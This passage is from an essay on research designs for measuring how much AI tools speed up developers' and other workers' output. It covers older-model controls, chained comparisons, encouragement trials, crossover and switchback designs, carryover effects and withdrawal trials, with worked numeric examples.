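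METR's 1.8x therefore estimates how much faster people reach one level of performance, on one task, with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. The uplift over no AI also depends on how much Opus 4.6 speeds up or slows down work on this task. If people work three times as fast with Opus 4.6 as by hand, then they work 5.4 times as fast with Fable 5 as by hand. If they take 19% longer with Opus 4.6, as developers did with early-2025 tools in METR's first trial, then they work only about 1.5 times as fast with Fable 5 as by hand (1.8 / 1.19). The second case seems unlikely for a model from 2026, but the pilot can't rule it out because it has no group working by hand.

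For some purposes, the gain over an older model is more useful than the gain over no AI. A company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade doesn't need to know how its staff would do without AI. A researcher who wants to know whether each new model speeds up AI research more than the last doesn't need a no-AI comparison either. Paskov and colleagues note that every control is relative to some existing technology, and that researchers should state which one. But if the control is updated with each generation of models, researchers can lose track of the total gain. One of their interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which each step looks modest while the absolute change becomes very large.

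### Can researchers multiply the gains?

Researchers could try to recover the total by chaining trials, as they do with warfarin and dabigatran. Suppose one trial finds that model B is 1.5 times as fast as model A, and another finds that model C is 1.8 times as fast as B. Then C should be 2.7 times as fast as A (1.5 × 1.8).

For one person doing one task to one standard, this is simple arithmetic. If T is the time with each model, then

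T(A) / T(C) = T(A) / T(B) × T(B) / T(C)

and the time with B cancels out. It cancels only if T(B) is the same in both trials, so the multiplication can fail when the trials use different tasks. In this made-up case, B is better than A at writing tests, and C is better than B at making code faster:

| Task | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 1.5x | 1.0x | 1.5x |
| Making code faster | 1.0x | 1.8x | 1.8x |

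If the first trial uses test-writing and the second uses code optimization, chaining their results gives 2.7x, which is wrong for both tasks. The chained estimate can also be wrong if the trials recruit different kinds of people or compare them at different levels of performance.

Gains on a set task may not carry over to ordinary work. Hua also counted how many pull requests developers merged per week when they switched to a newer Claude model, and compared them with developers who didn't switch. The gain was 2.4%, with a confidence interval from −4.9% to +10.2%, whereas a 1.8x speedup on everything would have allowed developers to merge up to 80% more. Hua likewise found no clear effect on merge rates when a government order made Fable 5 unavailable in June 2026. The model upgrades were mostly smaller than the one in METR's pilot, and developers may have used the better model to take on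 bigger changes instead of more of them. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that a whole week's work speeds up as much as a fine-tuning script.

Each link also adds uncertainty. Suppose the 1.5x has a confidence interval of 1.1x to 2.0x, and the 1.8x has one of 1.3x to 2.4x. If the two trials are independent, the interval for their product, 2.7x, runs from about 1.8x to 4.1x. With five links of similar precision, the total could be off by a factor of almost two in either direction.

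A chain of comparisons between models also needs a trial that compares one of them with no AI. METR's trial of early 2025 had a usable no-AI group, but it used self-chosen tasks and much older Claude models. To connect its result to Opus 4.6, researchers would have to compare those models with newer ones on similar work, if they can still access them. The late-2025 trial is more recent, but refusals made its estimate unreliable, and any estimate built on it would include the same error.

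Researchers can't shorten the chain much by choosing a very old model as the control. A developer who refuses to work by hand may find a model from 2023 nearly as bad, since it could suggest a few lines of code but not carry out a whole task. More people will refuse a control as it gets closer to no AI. A control that nearly everyone accepts therefore has to be fairly close to what they use now, so researchers learn less from it about the total value of AI.

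### Fixed tasks or the developers' own?

METR's pilot changed two things at once. It replaced the no-AI control with an older model, and it replaced developers' own tasks with a fixed one. Researchers can make either change without the other:

| | No-AI control | Older-model control |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tasks | Real work, but developers withhold tasks and refuse to enrol | Real work, with less reason to withhold tasks |
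| One fixed task | Nobody can withhold tasks, but some refuse to enrol | METR's pilot |

A fixed task with a no-AI group could supply the missing first link. Participants might accept it more easily than METR's earlier trials, because they would give up AI for one day on a task that isn't theirs, and their own projects wouldn't fall behind. METR could add such a group to its next trial with the fine-tuning script and compare all three conditions directly. People who refuse to work even one day without AI would still be missing, so researchers could let them enrol and randomize them only between the two models. This would show whether they also gain more from a better model than other participants do.

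A trial with fixed tasks needs more participants than METR's earlier trials, which could compare many tasks from the same developer. A person can be tested on speeding up a given script only once, because the second time they already know what works. Each participant contributes one result with one model, so differences in skill between people add noise. Suppose skill varies enough that about one person in six takes at least 65% longer than is typical. To estimate a speedup to within about 20% either way, a trial would need about 58 people per model, or 928 hours of work across two models at eight hours per person. Researchers could reduce the number of people needed by giving everyone a short test beforehand and adjusting for the result, as METR adjusted for forecast difficulty in its first trial.

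The loss of realism is harder to reduce. Hua objects that assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Part of that work is deciding what is worth doing and noticing when a problem has changed, and a participant with a fixed task does neither. The fine-tuning task also has a single score that a computer can calculate within minutes, so an AI model can try many changes and keep those that help. Work without such a score, like designing a feature that users will understand, may gain much less from AI.

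On a fixed task, participants also can't use their knowledge of their own projects. This matters because AI slowed developers in METR's first trial more on familiar kinds of task. On an unfamiliar script, a model can supply knowledge that the participant lacks, so a fixed task may well overstate how much AI helps people with code they know. The effect on a comparison between two models is less clear. A stronger model may need less guidance, which would most help people new to the code, but people who know the code may be better at giving it hard problems that the weaker model couldn't solve.

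It would help to test more tasks. Researchers could draw them at random from the past work of an AI company or an open-source project, so that the average reflects real work rather than one well-chosen example. A result on one task is weak evidence about the others. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues made a similar point about misuse studies, where finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others.

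Alternatively, researchers could keep METR's original design and change only the control. Developers would submit their own tasks, and researchers would randomly assign each one to be done with the newest model or an older one. If a task takes two hours with the newest model, four with the older one and 20 by hand, assigning it to the control would add two hours instead of 18, so the developer would have much less reason to withhold the task.

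## What can encouragement designs show once nearly everyone uses AI?

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose people to receive a nudge towards AI, such as an invitation, a training session, a free licence or a reminder, and leave everyone free to use AI or not. Nobody has a reason to refuse, because nobody has to give up a model they want to use. A trial that gives its comparison group an older model, by contrast, still has to forbid that group the newer one. Despite this advantage, METR did not include encouragement designs among the six other ways of studying productivity it listed when it reported its late-2025 results.

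Researchers analyze the results with the same ratio that corrects for noncompliance. They divide the difference in average output between people who got the nudge and people who didn't by the difference in the share using AI. For example, a reminder might raise AI use from 30% to 50% and average output by 4%. If the compliers, here the people the reminder persuaded, were about as productive as everyone else to begin with, using AI raised their output by 4% / 0.2, or 20%.

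In a well-known early example from a clinic in Indiana, around 1980, a computer reminded randomly selected doctors when a patient was due for a flu vaccination. The doctors could ignore the reminders. Those who got them vaccinated more of their patients, though most patients in both groups went unvaccinated, and researchers compared how many patients in each group were hospitalized. Statisticians who reanalyzed the data years later raised a problem that applies equally to AI. A reminder that a patient is at risk may lead the doctor to take other precautions, and researchers would wrongly attribute the effect of those precautions to the vaccine.

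### Three experiments with Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments at companies in 2022 and 2023, when GitHub Copilot mainly suggested the next few lines of code. Each company offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers, who could choose whether to use it. The other developers had to wait for access, which made these trials stricter than a pure encouragement design. Still, hardly anyone lost a tool they already relied on.

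| Company | Developers analyzed | What the chosen developers got | Effect of adopting Copilot on completed tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Access and emails | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 316 | Access, emails, training and encouragement from managers | +18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed Fortune 100 company | 3,030 | Access up to six weeks before colleagues | +54% | 43 points |
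| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | 10 points |

Cui and colleagues counted pull requests as completed tasks. The confidence interval for the combined effect runs from about 6% to 46%. They weighted each result by its precision, so Microsoft accounts for 64% of the combined figure. The unnamed company supplied more than 60% of the developers but accounts for only 6%. Everyone there had access to Copilot within six weeks, which left little time to compare developers with and without it.

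In the first two weeks of Microsoft's experiment, only 8.5% of the developers invited to use Copilot signed up. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5% within two weeks, but by April developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the experiment early. Until then, the invitation had raised completed tasks by 3.9%. Adoption had differed between the invited and control groups by only about 18 percentage points on average, so the estimated effect on adopters was 22%, with a standard error just as large.

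Once the control group had access, the original invitation served only as encouragement to use Copilot. In January 2024, 75.6% of the developers Microsoft had first invited had adopted it, compared with 64.0% of the others. Cui and colleagues kept the data from this period but gave more weight to weeks with a wider gap in adoption. On its own, a gap of 11.6 points is of little use, because the trial would need about 74 times as many people as one with full compliance to estimate an effect equally precisely.

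A second experiment at Accenture failed when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its records of who used Copilot were missing, but including the experiment under a conservative assumption about use lowers the combined effect from 26% to 21%. All these figures come from people using an early tool that was new to most of them. A company repeating the experiment today would struggle to find developers who had not already chosen an assistant.

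### When a nudge moves four people in a hundred

Suppose 92% of a company's developers already use AI and a reminder raises this to 96%. If AI makes the extra 4% of developers 20% more productive, average output rises by 0.04 × 20%, or 0.8%. This is 1/25 of the effect with full compliance, while output still varies just as much between developers. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, a trial that would need 400 developers with full compliance now needs 625 times as many, or 250,000.

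Once nearly everyone uses AI, encouragement can change few people's behavior, and even a very large trial is too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. In *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, Berndt and colleagues (2026) registered a trial of incentives for engineers at a manufacturing firm to use a new AI assistant. They expected about 1,500 teams in three groups, enough to detect a change of roughly 6% in average productivity. If the incentives led 30% of the engineers to start using the assistant, the trial could detect a 20% effect on those engineers' productivity. If the incentives led only 4% to start, the assistant would have to raise those engineers' productivity by 150% before the trial was likely to detect the effect.

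The share of people who respond is also uncertain. With 1,000 developers in each group, the interval around a four-point rise runs from about 1.9 to 6.1 points. Even if researchers knew that output had risen by exactly 0.8%, the effect on the people who responded could be anywhere from 13% to 42%.

Small side effects of the nudge also cause large errors. Suppose the reminder makes everyone work slightly harder, which raises output by 0.4% regardless of AI use. Dividing by 0.04 turns this into 10 percentage points, so the estimate rises from 20% to 30%. If the nudge had changed AI use for 40% of people, the same side effect would add one point.

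### Who responds to a nudge?

Someone who has ignored AI for years and starts using it because of an email probably expected little from it. Economists describe such people with marginal treatment effects, which James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil developed to measure the average effect on people who are indifferent between taking the treatment and going without it.

To picture this, line up all the developers from the keenest to the most reluctant. When 92% use AI, they are the first 92% of the line, and a nudge that raises use to 96% measures the average effect on the people between those two points. In this made-up case, AI saves the keenest person 40% of their time, and the saving falls steadily to zero at the end of the line. For someone a fraction u of the way along,

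saving = 40% × (1 − u)

and the average over any stretch is the saving at its midpoint:

| The nudge raises use | Midpoint u | Saving the trial finds |
|---|---|---|
| From 8% to 42% | 0.25 | 30% |
| From 40% to 60% | 0.50 | 20% |
| From 92% to 96% | 0.94 | 2.4% |

The average saving is 20% across all developers and 21.6% among the 92% who already use AI. The last trial correctly estimates a 2.4% saving for the developers whose AI use it changed, but that figure greatly understates the general effect of AI. The trial would also be nearly impossible to run, because it would have to detect an overall saving of about 0.1% (2.4% for 4% of the developers).

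But keen users don't always gain the most. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 customer service agents at the online retailer Alibaba in early 2024, about half of whom were randomly assigned an AI assistant. The agents with the lowest previous customer ratings used it most, in 39% of their chats, and access raised their ratings by 0.81 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated fifth used it in only 18% of chats, and their ratings fell by 0.28. This fits the sloping line. However, Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of about 170,000 programmers, novices used AI most but experienced developers got nearly all the gains. If that holds, late adopters may gain more than early ones.

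People also respond to nudges for reasons unrelated to AI. Cui and colleagues suggest that junior developers, who may gain more from AI, could also be the ones who still read every email. Or the people who respond might write little code and so have little to gain.

An encouragement trial in a workplace where nearly everyone uses AI can't show which of these is true for heavy users, because the encouragement doesn't change what they do. To find out, researchers would have to encourage them not to use AI, or change how much and in what way they use it.

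### Encouraging people to stop

A company could ask randomly chosen developers to try a day without AI and let them ignore the request. If 20% responded, the trial would need a sample 25 times as large as with full compliance, as with offers of money to stop using AI. That is demanding but possible for a large company. In the sloping example, though, a trial that lowered use from 92% to 72% would measure an average saving of 7.2%, because the people closest to giving up AI anyway would comply first, while the heaviest users would carry on as usual. Some developers would presumably also comply only on days full of meetings, when AI matters least.

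The request to avoid AI may affect more than how much AI developers use. Developers who think their manager disapproves of AI may hide their use, which makes the request look more effective than it was. Others may postpone difficult work, as can happen in a short paid trial. If researchers count only the work finished on the AI-free day, the benefit of AI then looks larger than it is.

Software can make a request to abstain from AI harder to ignore. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* is a study of about two weeks. Participants use AI as normal, then face a block they can bypass, then a full block, and then return to normal use. The bypassable block comes close to encouraging abstention, since anyone who really wants AI can still use it.

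To measure uplift this way, researchers would need to switch on the bypassable block on random days and measure output. A log of the bypasses would show which work people are least willing to do without AI, information that METR's late-2025 trial lacked. But getting around a block takes time and breaks concentration, which would slow down people who keep using AI on blocked days and inflate the estimated benefit of AI.

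### Encouraging people to use AI more

If 92% of people in a survey use AI, some of them use it all day and others once a month, so there may be plenty of room to increase how much they use it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave a random half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. Over 90% of those with a licence tried it, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6% to 75%.

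When use is uneven, the estimated effect of using AI depends on what counts as use. Workers who got a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. If trying Copilot once counts as use, the estimated effect is close to 1.3 hours, because nearly everyone tried it. Dillon and colleagues instead counted people who used it in at least half of the weeks, and estimated a saving of 3.6 hours a week.

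The 3.6-hour estimate is correct only if occasional use saves no time. Suppose 100 licences create 36 regular users and 55 occasional ones, who together save 130 hours a week. Attributing all of that time to the regular users gives 3.6 hours each. But if each occasional user saves half an hour, they account for 27.5 of the 130 hours, and the regular users save only about 2.8 hours each.

Ni and colleagues avoided the cutoff by measuring the share of each agent's chats that involved AI. Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2%. Agents used it in about 29% of chats on an average day, and going from no use to use in every chat would cut that time by an estimated 32%. This estimate assumes that each additional chat with AI brings the same benefit, and only 6% of the agents with access used it in every chat.

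Some newer trials target people who have AI but rarely use it. Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered a trial with about 10,000 employees of a large European bank. Four equal groups would get emails suggesting uses of AI, short training sessions, both, or neither. The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. The researchers also planned to count messages to Google's Gemini, which would help distinguish employees who use more AI from those who only switch assistants. To learn about uplift, the bank would still need a measure of output, not just employees' own reports of time saved.

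### Does training help even without AI?

Good training in using AI may teach people to break a problem into parts or to write clearer instructions, which would help them without AI too. The calculated effect of AI would then wrongly include the benefit of those skills.

A trial with two separate nudges, like the one at the bank, offers a partial check. Suppose emails and training each raise AI use by 10 percentage points, but output rises by 2% with the emails and by 5% with the training. The implied effects of AI are then 20% and 50%. Either the training helps in some other way or it persuades people who gain more from AI. Researchers couldn't tell which from the trial, but they would know not to rely on the 50% estimate.

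Ni and colleagues also checked the 18% of agents who had access to the assistant but never used it. If access affected work only through use, these agents' results should not have changed, and Ni and colleagues found no significant change. This check gets weaker as AI spreads because there are fewer non-users, and it can't detect a side effect that occurs only among users.

Encouraging people to use AI can change more than how much they use it. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) divided 388 employees of the retailer Gap, all with access to Copilot, into two groups. Pairs in the first group worked as they liked, while pairs in the second had to discuss the task on a call and let Copilot draft a document from the transcript. The second group produced fewer and worse documents. However, only 37 of 165 participants followed the procedure as intended,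 and the others often couldn't connect with their partner. The two groups also worked at different times of day. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the procedure, and it doesn't measure the value of having Copilot, since both groups had it.

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes the other experiment, which involved 515 startups. All of them got AI credits, access to leading models and technical training, and a random group also learned how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The startups in that group found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks than the rest. But advice on reorganizing a company could raise output even if the company used no more AI than before, so dividing the 12% by the 44% would not give a valid estimate of uplift.

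Rules about AI can also encourage people to use it. *Making Workers AI Ready*, a trial plan, combines information about AI's benefits with a clear statement of when workers may use it. Clear permission might lead people to use AI more, or only to admit to it more often, so researchers should measure use with software logs rather than surveys.

### Agents, budgets and better tools

Encouraging developers to hand whole tasks to an agent may be the most promising of these nudges, because many daily AI users may still rely on it mainly for suggestions and questions. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones, though finished output rose much less. Developers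 chose when to adopt these tools, so part of the increase may reflect who adopted them and when.

If a nudge led 30% of developers to start using agents, and agents made them 20% more productive, average output would rise by 6%, which a large company could detect. The trial would measure the gain from agents over the way those developers already used AI, much like a comparison with an older model. The nudge could have side effects here too, because a developer preparing a project for agents may write better tests and documentation, which also speed up work by hand.

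Companies can also randomize how much AI people may use. AI providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, so an employer could give some developers a larger monthly budget than others. For example, developers with a $200 limit might spend $190 on average, while those with a $600 limit might spend $430 and get 6% more done. The extra $240 would then have raised output by 6%. The first $190 probably adds more than the 5% this rate implies, because developers are likely to spend their first dollars where AI helps most.

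Giving developers a larger AI budget doesn't teach them anything, so it avoids the main objection to training. But developers on a tight budget may spend time choosing cheaper models and shortening their instructions, and some may pay for a private account. Budget limits affect heavy users, whom reminder emails miss, because heavy users are the ones who run out. These users could object to a low limit for the same reason they object to working without AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by raising the budget for a random half of developers and leaving the rest at their current budget.

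Offering a better tool works the same way. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* is a study of programmers who adopted Claude Code.

That 2026 study acknowledges that developers may adopt the tool just when they start a project that suits it, which its statistical checks can't rule out. It suggests looking for price changes or eligibility rules that affect who adopts. A company that sells AI tools could create a price difference itself by offering a random group of customers a discount on its best agent. Nobody would lose anything, and the company could compare how much work the two groups finished, counting customers who ignored the discount in the group that was offered it.

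## Can each person serve as their own control?

Encouragement trials need very large samples partly because they compare different people, whose working speeds vary widely. A crossover trial avoids much of this variation by having each participant work both with and without AI, in random order, and comparing the results within each person. Both of METR's developer trials were crossovers that switched conditions from task to task.

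### Why fewer people are enough

Suppose results have variance σ² in each condition, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's result with AI and their result without it. The variance of the difference between a person's two results is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

If fast developers are fast in both conditions, ρ is high and most of the variation between people cancels out. The average difference within N people has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N. If researchers split the N people into two equal groups, the difference between the group averages has variance 4σ²/N. A crossover therefore needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people for the same precision. That is half as many when ρ is 0, because each person supplies two results, and an eighth as many when ρ is 0.75. With ρ at 0.75, the comparison of two AI models on a fixed task, which needed about 116 people in the earlier example, would need about 15, provided that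 each could do two comparable tasks.

Random order also removes the effect of changes over time. Suppose tasks take 100 minutes by hand and 80 with AI, but everyone gets 10 minutes faster in the second month. People who start with AI go from 80 minutes to 90, and people who start without it go from 100 to 70. AI appears to save 10 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second, which average to the correct 20.

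However, crossovers are more vulnerable to missing data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, point out that a person who misses one period provides no within-person comparison. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossovers only when the patient's condition is stable and the treatment works promptly and wears off soon after it stops. AI works promptly, but its effects may last after people stop using it.

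### Trials of one person or a whole city

An N-of-1 trial is a crossover trial in one person, who switches between conditions several times. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* traces its use in clinical medicine to a patient with severe asthma in 1986. Repeated switches are needed because a single switch can't separate a person's response to a treatment from a good or bad week. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, note that people who seem to respond in a first crossover often don't in a second.

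METR's first trial gives a rough idea of how much work an N-of-1 trial of AI would take. Its standard error implies that a task commonly takes about 1.85 times as long as its forecast difficulty suggests, or is quicker by the same factor. With that much variation, a developer would need to do about 88 tasks with AI and 88 without to estimate their own speedup to within about 20% either way. At two hours per task, that is almost nine weeks of full-time work.

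Technology firms use a similar design, called a switchback experiment, on whole systems. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new fare algorithm. If only some drivers get the new fares, they may change their behavior and affect business for the others, so the company switches the entire city between the two algorithms every hour or two. Software teams have the same problem when developers with AI produce more code for colleagues without it to review. A company could avoid this by switching AI on and off for the whole team.

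*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) emphasizes that a switchback gives many observations but few independent comparisons. If a team of ten developers flips a coin each workday for four weeks to decide whether everyone uses AI that day, it has 200 developer-days but only 20 coin flips. If it flips weekly, it has four flips and 16 possible schedules, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance at least one time in 16.

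### Randomizing tasks, weeks or people

The choice of what to randomize determines what participants have to accept and how they can avoid it:

| What researchers randomize | What participants must accept | How they can avoid working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | No AI on about half of the tasks they submit | Withhold tasks, or abandon them after the draw |
| Each day or week | No AI for any work on about half of the days or weeks | Postpone tasks until AI is back, or take time off |
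| Each person | A 50% chance of no AI for the whole trial | Refuse to enrol, or drop out after the draw |

Randomizing by person gives participants no reason to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects it would bring more refusals to take part and less precise results. People who enrol may also quit after being assigned to a group. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of people teaching themselves with or without AI, 20 participants in the group without AI withdrew before the final exam, compared with 9 in the AI group.

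In medicine, a crossover can make recruitment easier. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reports that many patients dislike the chance of never getting the active treatment, and a crossover guarantees it to everyone. But a crossover may deter developers who already use AI, because all of them would have to work without it for part of the trial, whereas half would keep it throughout in a trial randomized by person. A developer who could tolerate two weeks without AI but not four may still prefer a crossover that removes it for two weeks to a trial that might remove it for four.

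Randomizing which tasks allow AI doesn't control when people do them. In METR's first trial, developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that if developers saved the no-AI tasks for when they had the most energy, working with AI would look slower than it was. No developer reported doing this, but researchers could prevent it by randomizing the order too.

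### Effects that carry over

Carryover is an effect of one condition that lasts into the next, and in AI trials it can make AI's measured benefit too small or too large. One developer in METR's first trial learned from Cursor how to write a kind of test they had never written before. If they had to write the next such test without AI, the earlier help would have made them faster, and the trial would have understated AI's benefit. Notes and automated tests that a developer writes with AI can have the same effect. But if AI leaves behind code that the developer doesn't understand, later work without AI takes longer, and the trial overstates AI's benefit.

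Going without AI may also affect later work with it. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after getting it back, these users still reported using it less than people who had given it up for a day. The usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference, so the change may be mostly in how people perceived their use.

Loss of skill is a more serious worry. Becker and colleagues warn that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, in which case a measured speedup could mostly reflect how much slower they have become without AI.

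*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people suddenly lose AI. Participants solved fraction problems for about ten minutes, some with GPT-5 and some without, then everyone did three more problems unaided. In the larger of two such experiments, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. An earlier experiment found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules probably removed more weak participants from the no-AI group. In the larger experiment, people who had mainly asked AI for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints, though participants chose how to use it.

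Such a drop may reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. All groups got better at working unaided, but the group with the cheapest hints improved by 1.32 correct placements a minute and the group without AI by 1.95. The difference is weak evidence because it could fairly easily be due to chance. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's trial of learning a new Python library, participants who had used AI scored 17% lower on the later test.

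Other studies found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. On a test taken a week later without any help, those who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50%. Most students who used AI worked with it, for example by asking it to explain concepts, rather than having it do the work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of call center workers who handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it.

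Most of this evidence comes from people learning something new, often in under an hour. An experienced developer has less to learn from AI and more skill to lose. A closer comparison is a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, who did worse without AI after getting used to it than they had before, according to *Brainrot* (2026). But the study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Researchers therefore can't assume they know whether carryover makes AI look better or worse, and would need to measure it.

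### Can a washout period remove carryover?

Medical trials often include a washout period, in which patients take neither treatment while the first one wears off. For a developer moving from AI to working by hand, a washout would be some time without AI before measurement starts. Suppose a typical task takes 80 minutes with AI. Without it, the developer needs 130 minutes for the first three days and 110 after that. Over a five-day week, by-hand tasks average 122 minutes, so AI reduces task time by 34%. If researchers exclude the first three days, the reduction is 27%.

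Ignoring early results like this is called an analytic washout, or a burn-in period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) shows that halving the error of a standard switchback with carryover requires an experiment eight times as long. Suitable burn-in periods bring this close to four times as long, which is what researchers would need without carryover.

Their result applies to systems that settle quickly. But *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* warns that an analytic washout depends on untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts. A developer may need a few days to remember old commands and months to regain the ability to find a subtle bug unaided. A longer washout also means more time without AI, so more developers would refuse to take part.

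A washout period can't remove a permanent change. Li and colleagues give the example of a vaccine, which makes a crossover inappropriate because patients don't return to their original state. A developer can't unlearn what they learned from AI, and AI-written code stays in the project. Researchers could limit the effects of leftover code by randomly assigning each of a developer's projects to work with or without AI. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against switchbacks when carryover is large, switching is costly or the system changes rapidly. All three conditions could apply to AI-assisted programming.

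### When work waits for AI to come back

Randomizing by week lets participants postpone work until AI is back, as they can in a short paid trial. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go four working days without language models. One said they had been putting things off and should start now that the study was over. Another gave up on tasks such as organizing information, and said they wouldn't have joined if they'd had a coding assignment that week. Some accepted lower-quality work, so the tasks they finished weren't fully comparable to those done with AI.

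As a made-up example, suppose 16 tasks arrive each week. Eight suit AI and take one hour with it or four without. The other eight take two hours either way. A developer alternates between weeks with and without AI:

| | Tasks finished | Hours worked | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing postponed** | | | |
| Week without AI | 16 | 48 | 3 |
| Week with AI | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
| **AI-suited tasks wait** | | | |
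| Week without AI | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Week with AI | 24 | 32 | 1.33 |

When the developer does each week's tasks as they arrive, AI halves the hours. If the developer instead postpones AI-suited tasks until the week with AI, the time per task falls by only a third, from 2 hours to 1.33, which understates the saving. The number of tasks finished per week triples, even though the developer finishes the same 32 tasks over the two weeks either way. Total hours are even more misleading, since the developer works twice as long in the week with AI.

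Adjusting for the type of task doesn't help. The other eight tasks are the only ones the developer does in both kinds of week, and AI saves no time on those. For the AI-suited tasks, researchers have no completion times without AI.

Bojinov and colleagues assume that results in one period don't depend on later assignments. This is usually reasonable for ride-hailing companies, because passengers don't know the next hour's fares, but a developer who knows that AI will be back on Monday can postpone work until then. Researchers could draw each day's condition that morning, but a developer who gets a day without AI still has an even chance of having it the next day. Longer periods make it harder to postpone urgent work, but participants have to go longer without AI. If researchers randomize by task, postponing a task doesn't help, because a task assigned to be done without AI stays that way.

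### Several agents at once

Randomizing by task has a different problem when developers run several AI agents in parallel. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a developer starts three agents on three such tasks, and each agent takes an hour and needs 10 minutes of the developer's attention. The speedup depends on what researchers measure:

| Measure | By hand | Three agents | Speedup |
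|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish of a task | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | None |
| Working time divided by tasks finished | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 3x |
| Attention per task | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 6x |

If the developer reports an hour for each task, the reports add up to three hours of work in one hour. Counting only attention avoids this, but the developer has 30 minutes left over. The speedup is 3x if they spend that time waiting and 6x if they use it for other work as productively as usual.

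That other work may well be a task assigned to be done without AI. If the developer does it in short stretches between checks on the agents, it might take 75 minutes instead of 60. The extra 15 minutes would count as an effect of working without AI, even though checking on the agents caused them. Because the time for one task depends on which other tasks allow AI, comparing the two kinds of task no longer shows what would happen if the developer had AI for everything or for nothing.

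METR considers the time measurements in its second trial unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. Developers in its first trial also sometimes worked on several tasks at a time, but on tasks where AI was allowed, they spent only about 4% of their time waiting for it.

Researchers could deal with both overlapping and postponed work by agreeing on a task list in advance, as in a short paid trial, then randomizing which weeks allow AI and which tasks belong to each week. In the example, the developer would get a list of 16 tasks each week and record the total hours needed to finish it. The totals would average 24 hours with AI and 48 without, however many agents ran at once. Developers would have to finish every task, including AI-suited ones in weeks without AI, so some developers would withhold tasks or refuse to take part.

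### Starting with the treatment and taking it away

Medicine has a design for patients who won't accept starting on a placebo. In a randomized withdrawal trial, everyone gets the drug first, and researchers then randomly take some patients off it. Weiss and Brunner (2026), in *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval*, describe how this became the usual way to test a newer class of drugs for childhood arthritis, once effective treatments had made ordinary placebo groups hard to justify. The trials have three stages:

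1. All the children take the new drug.
2. Those who improve by a set amount are randomly assigned to continue with it or switch to a placebo.
3. Children whose arthritis flares up can go back on the drug.

Families find this more acceptable because every child gets the drug immediately and spends as little time as possible on a placebo. An AI trial could borrow the third stage by giving developers AI back after, say, four hours stuck on a task. Developers might accept the no-AI condition more readily if they knew there was a limit on how long they could be stuck. As with abandoned tasks, researchers would still know that the task takes at least four hours by hand.

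Developers who already use AI have in effect completed the first stage. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the second stage, and they argue that such experiments will become more necessary as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks.

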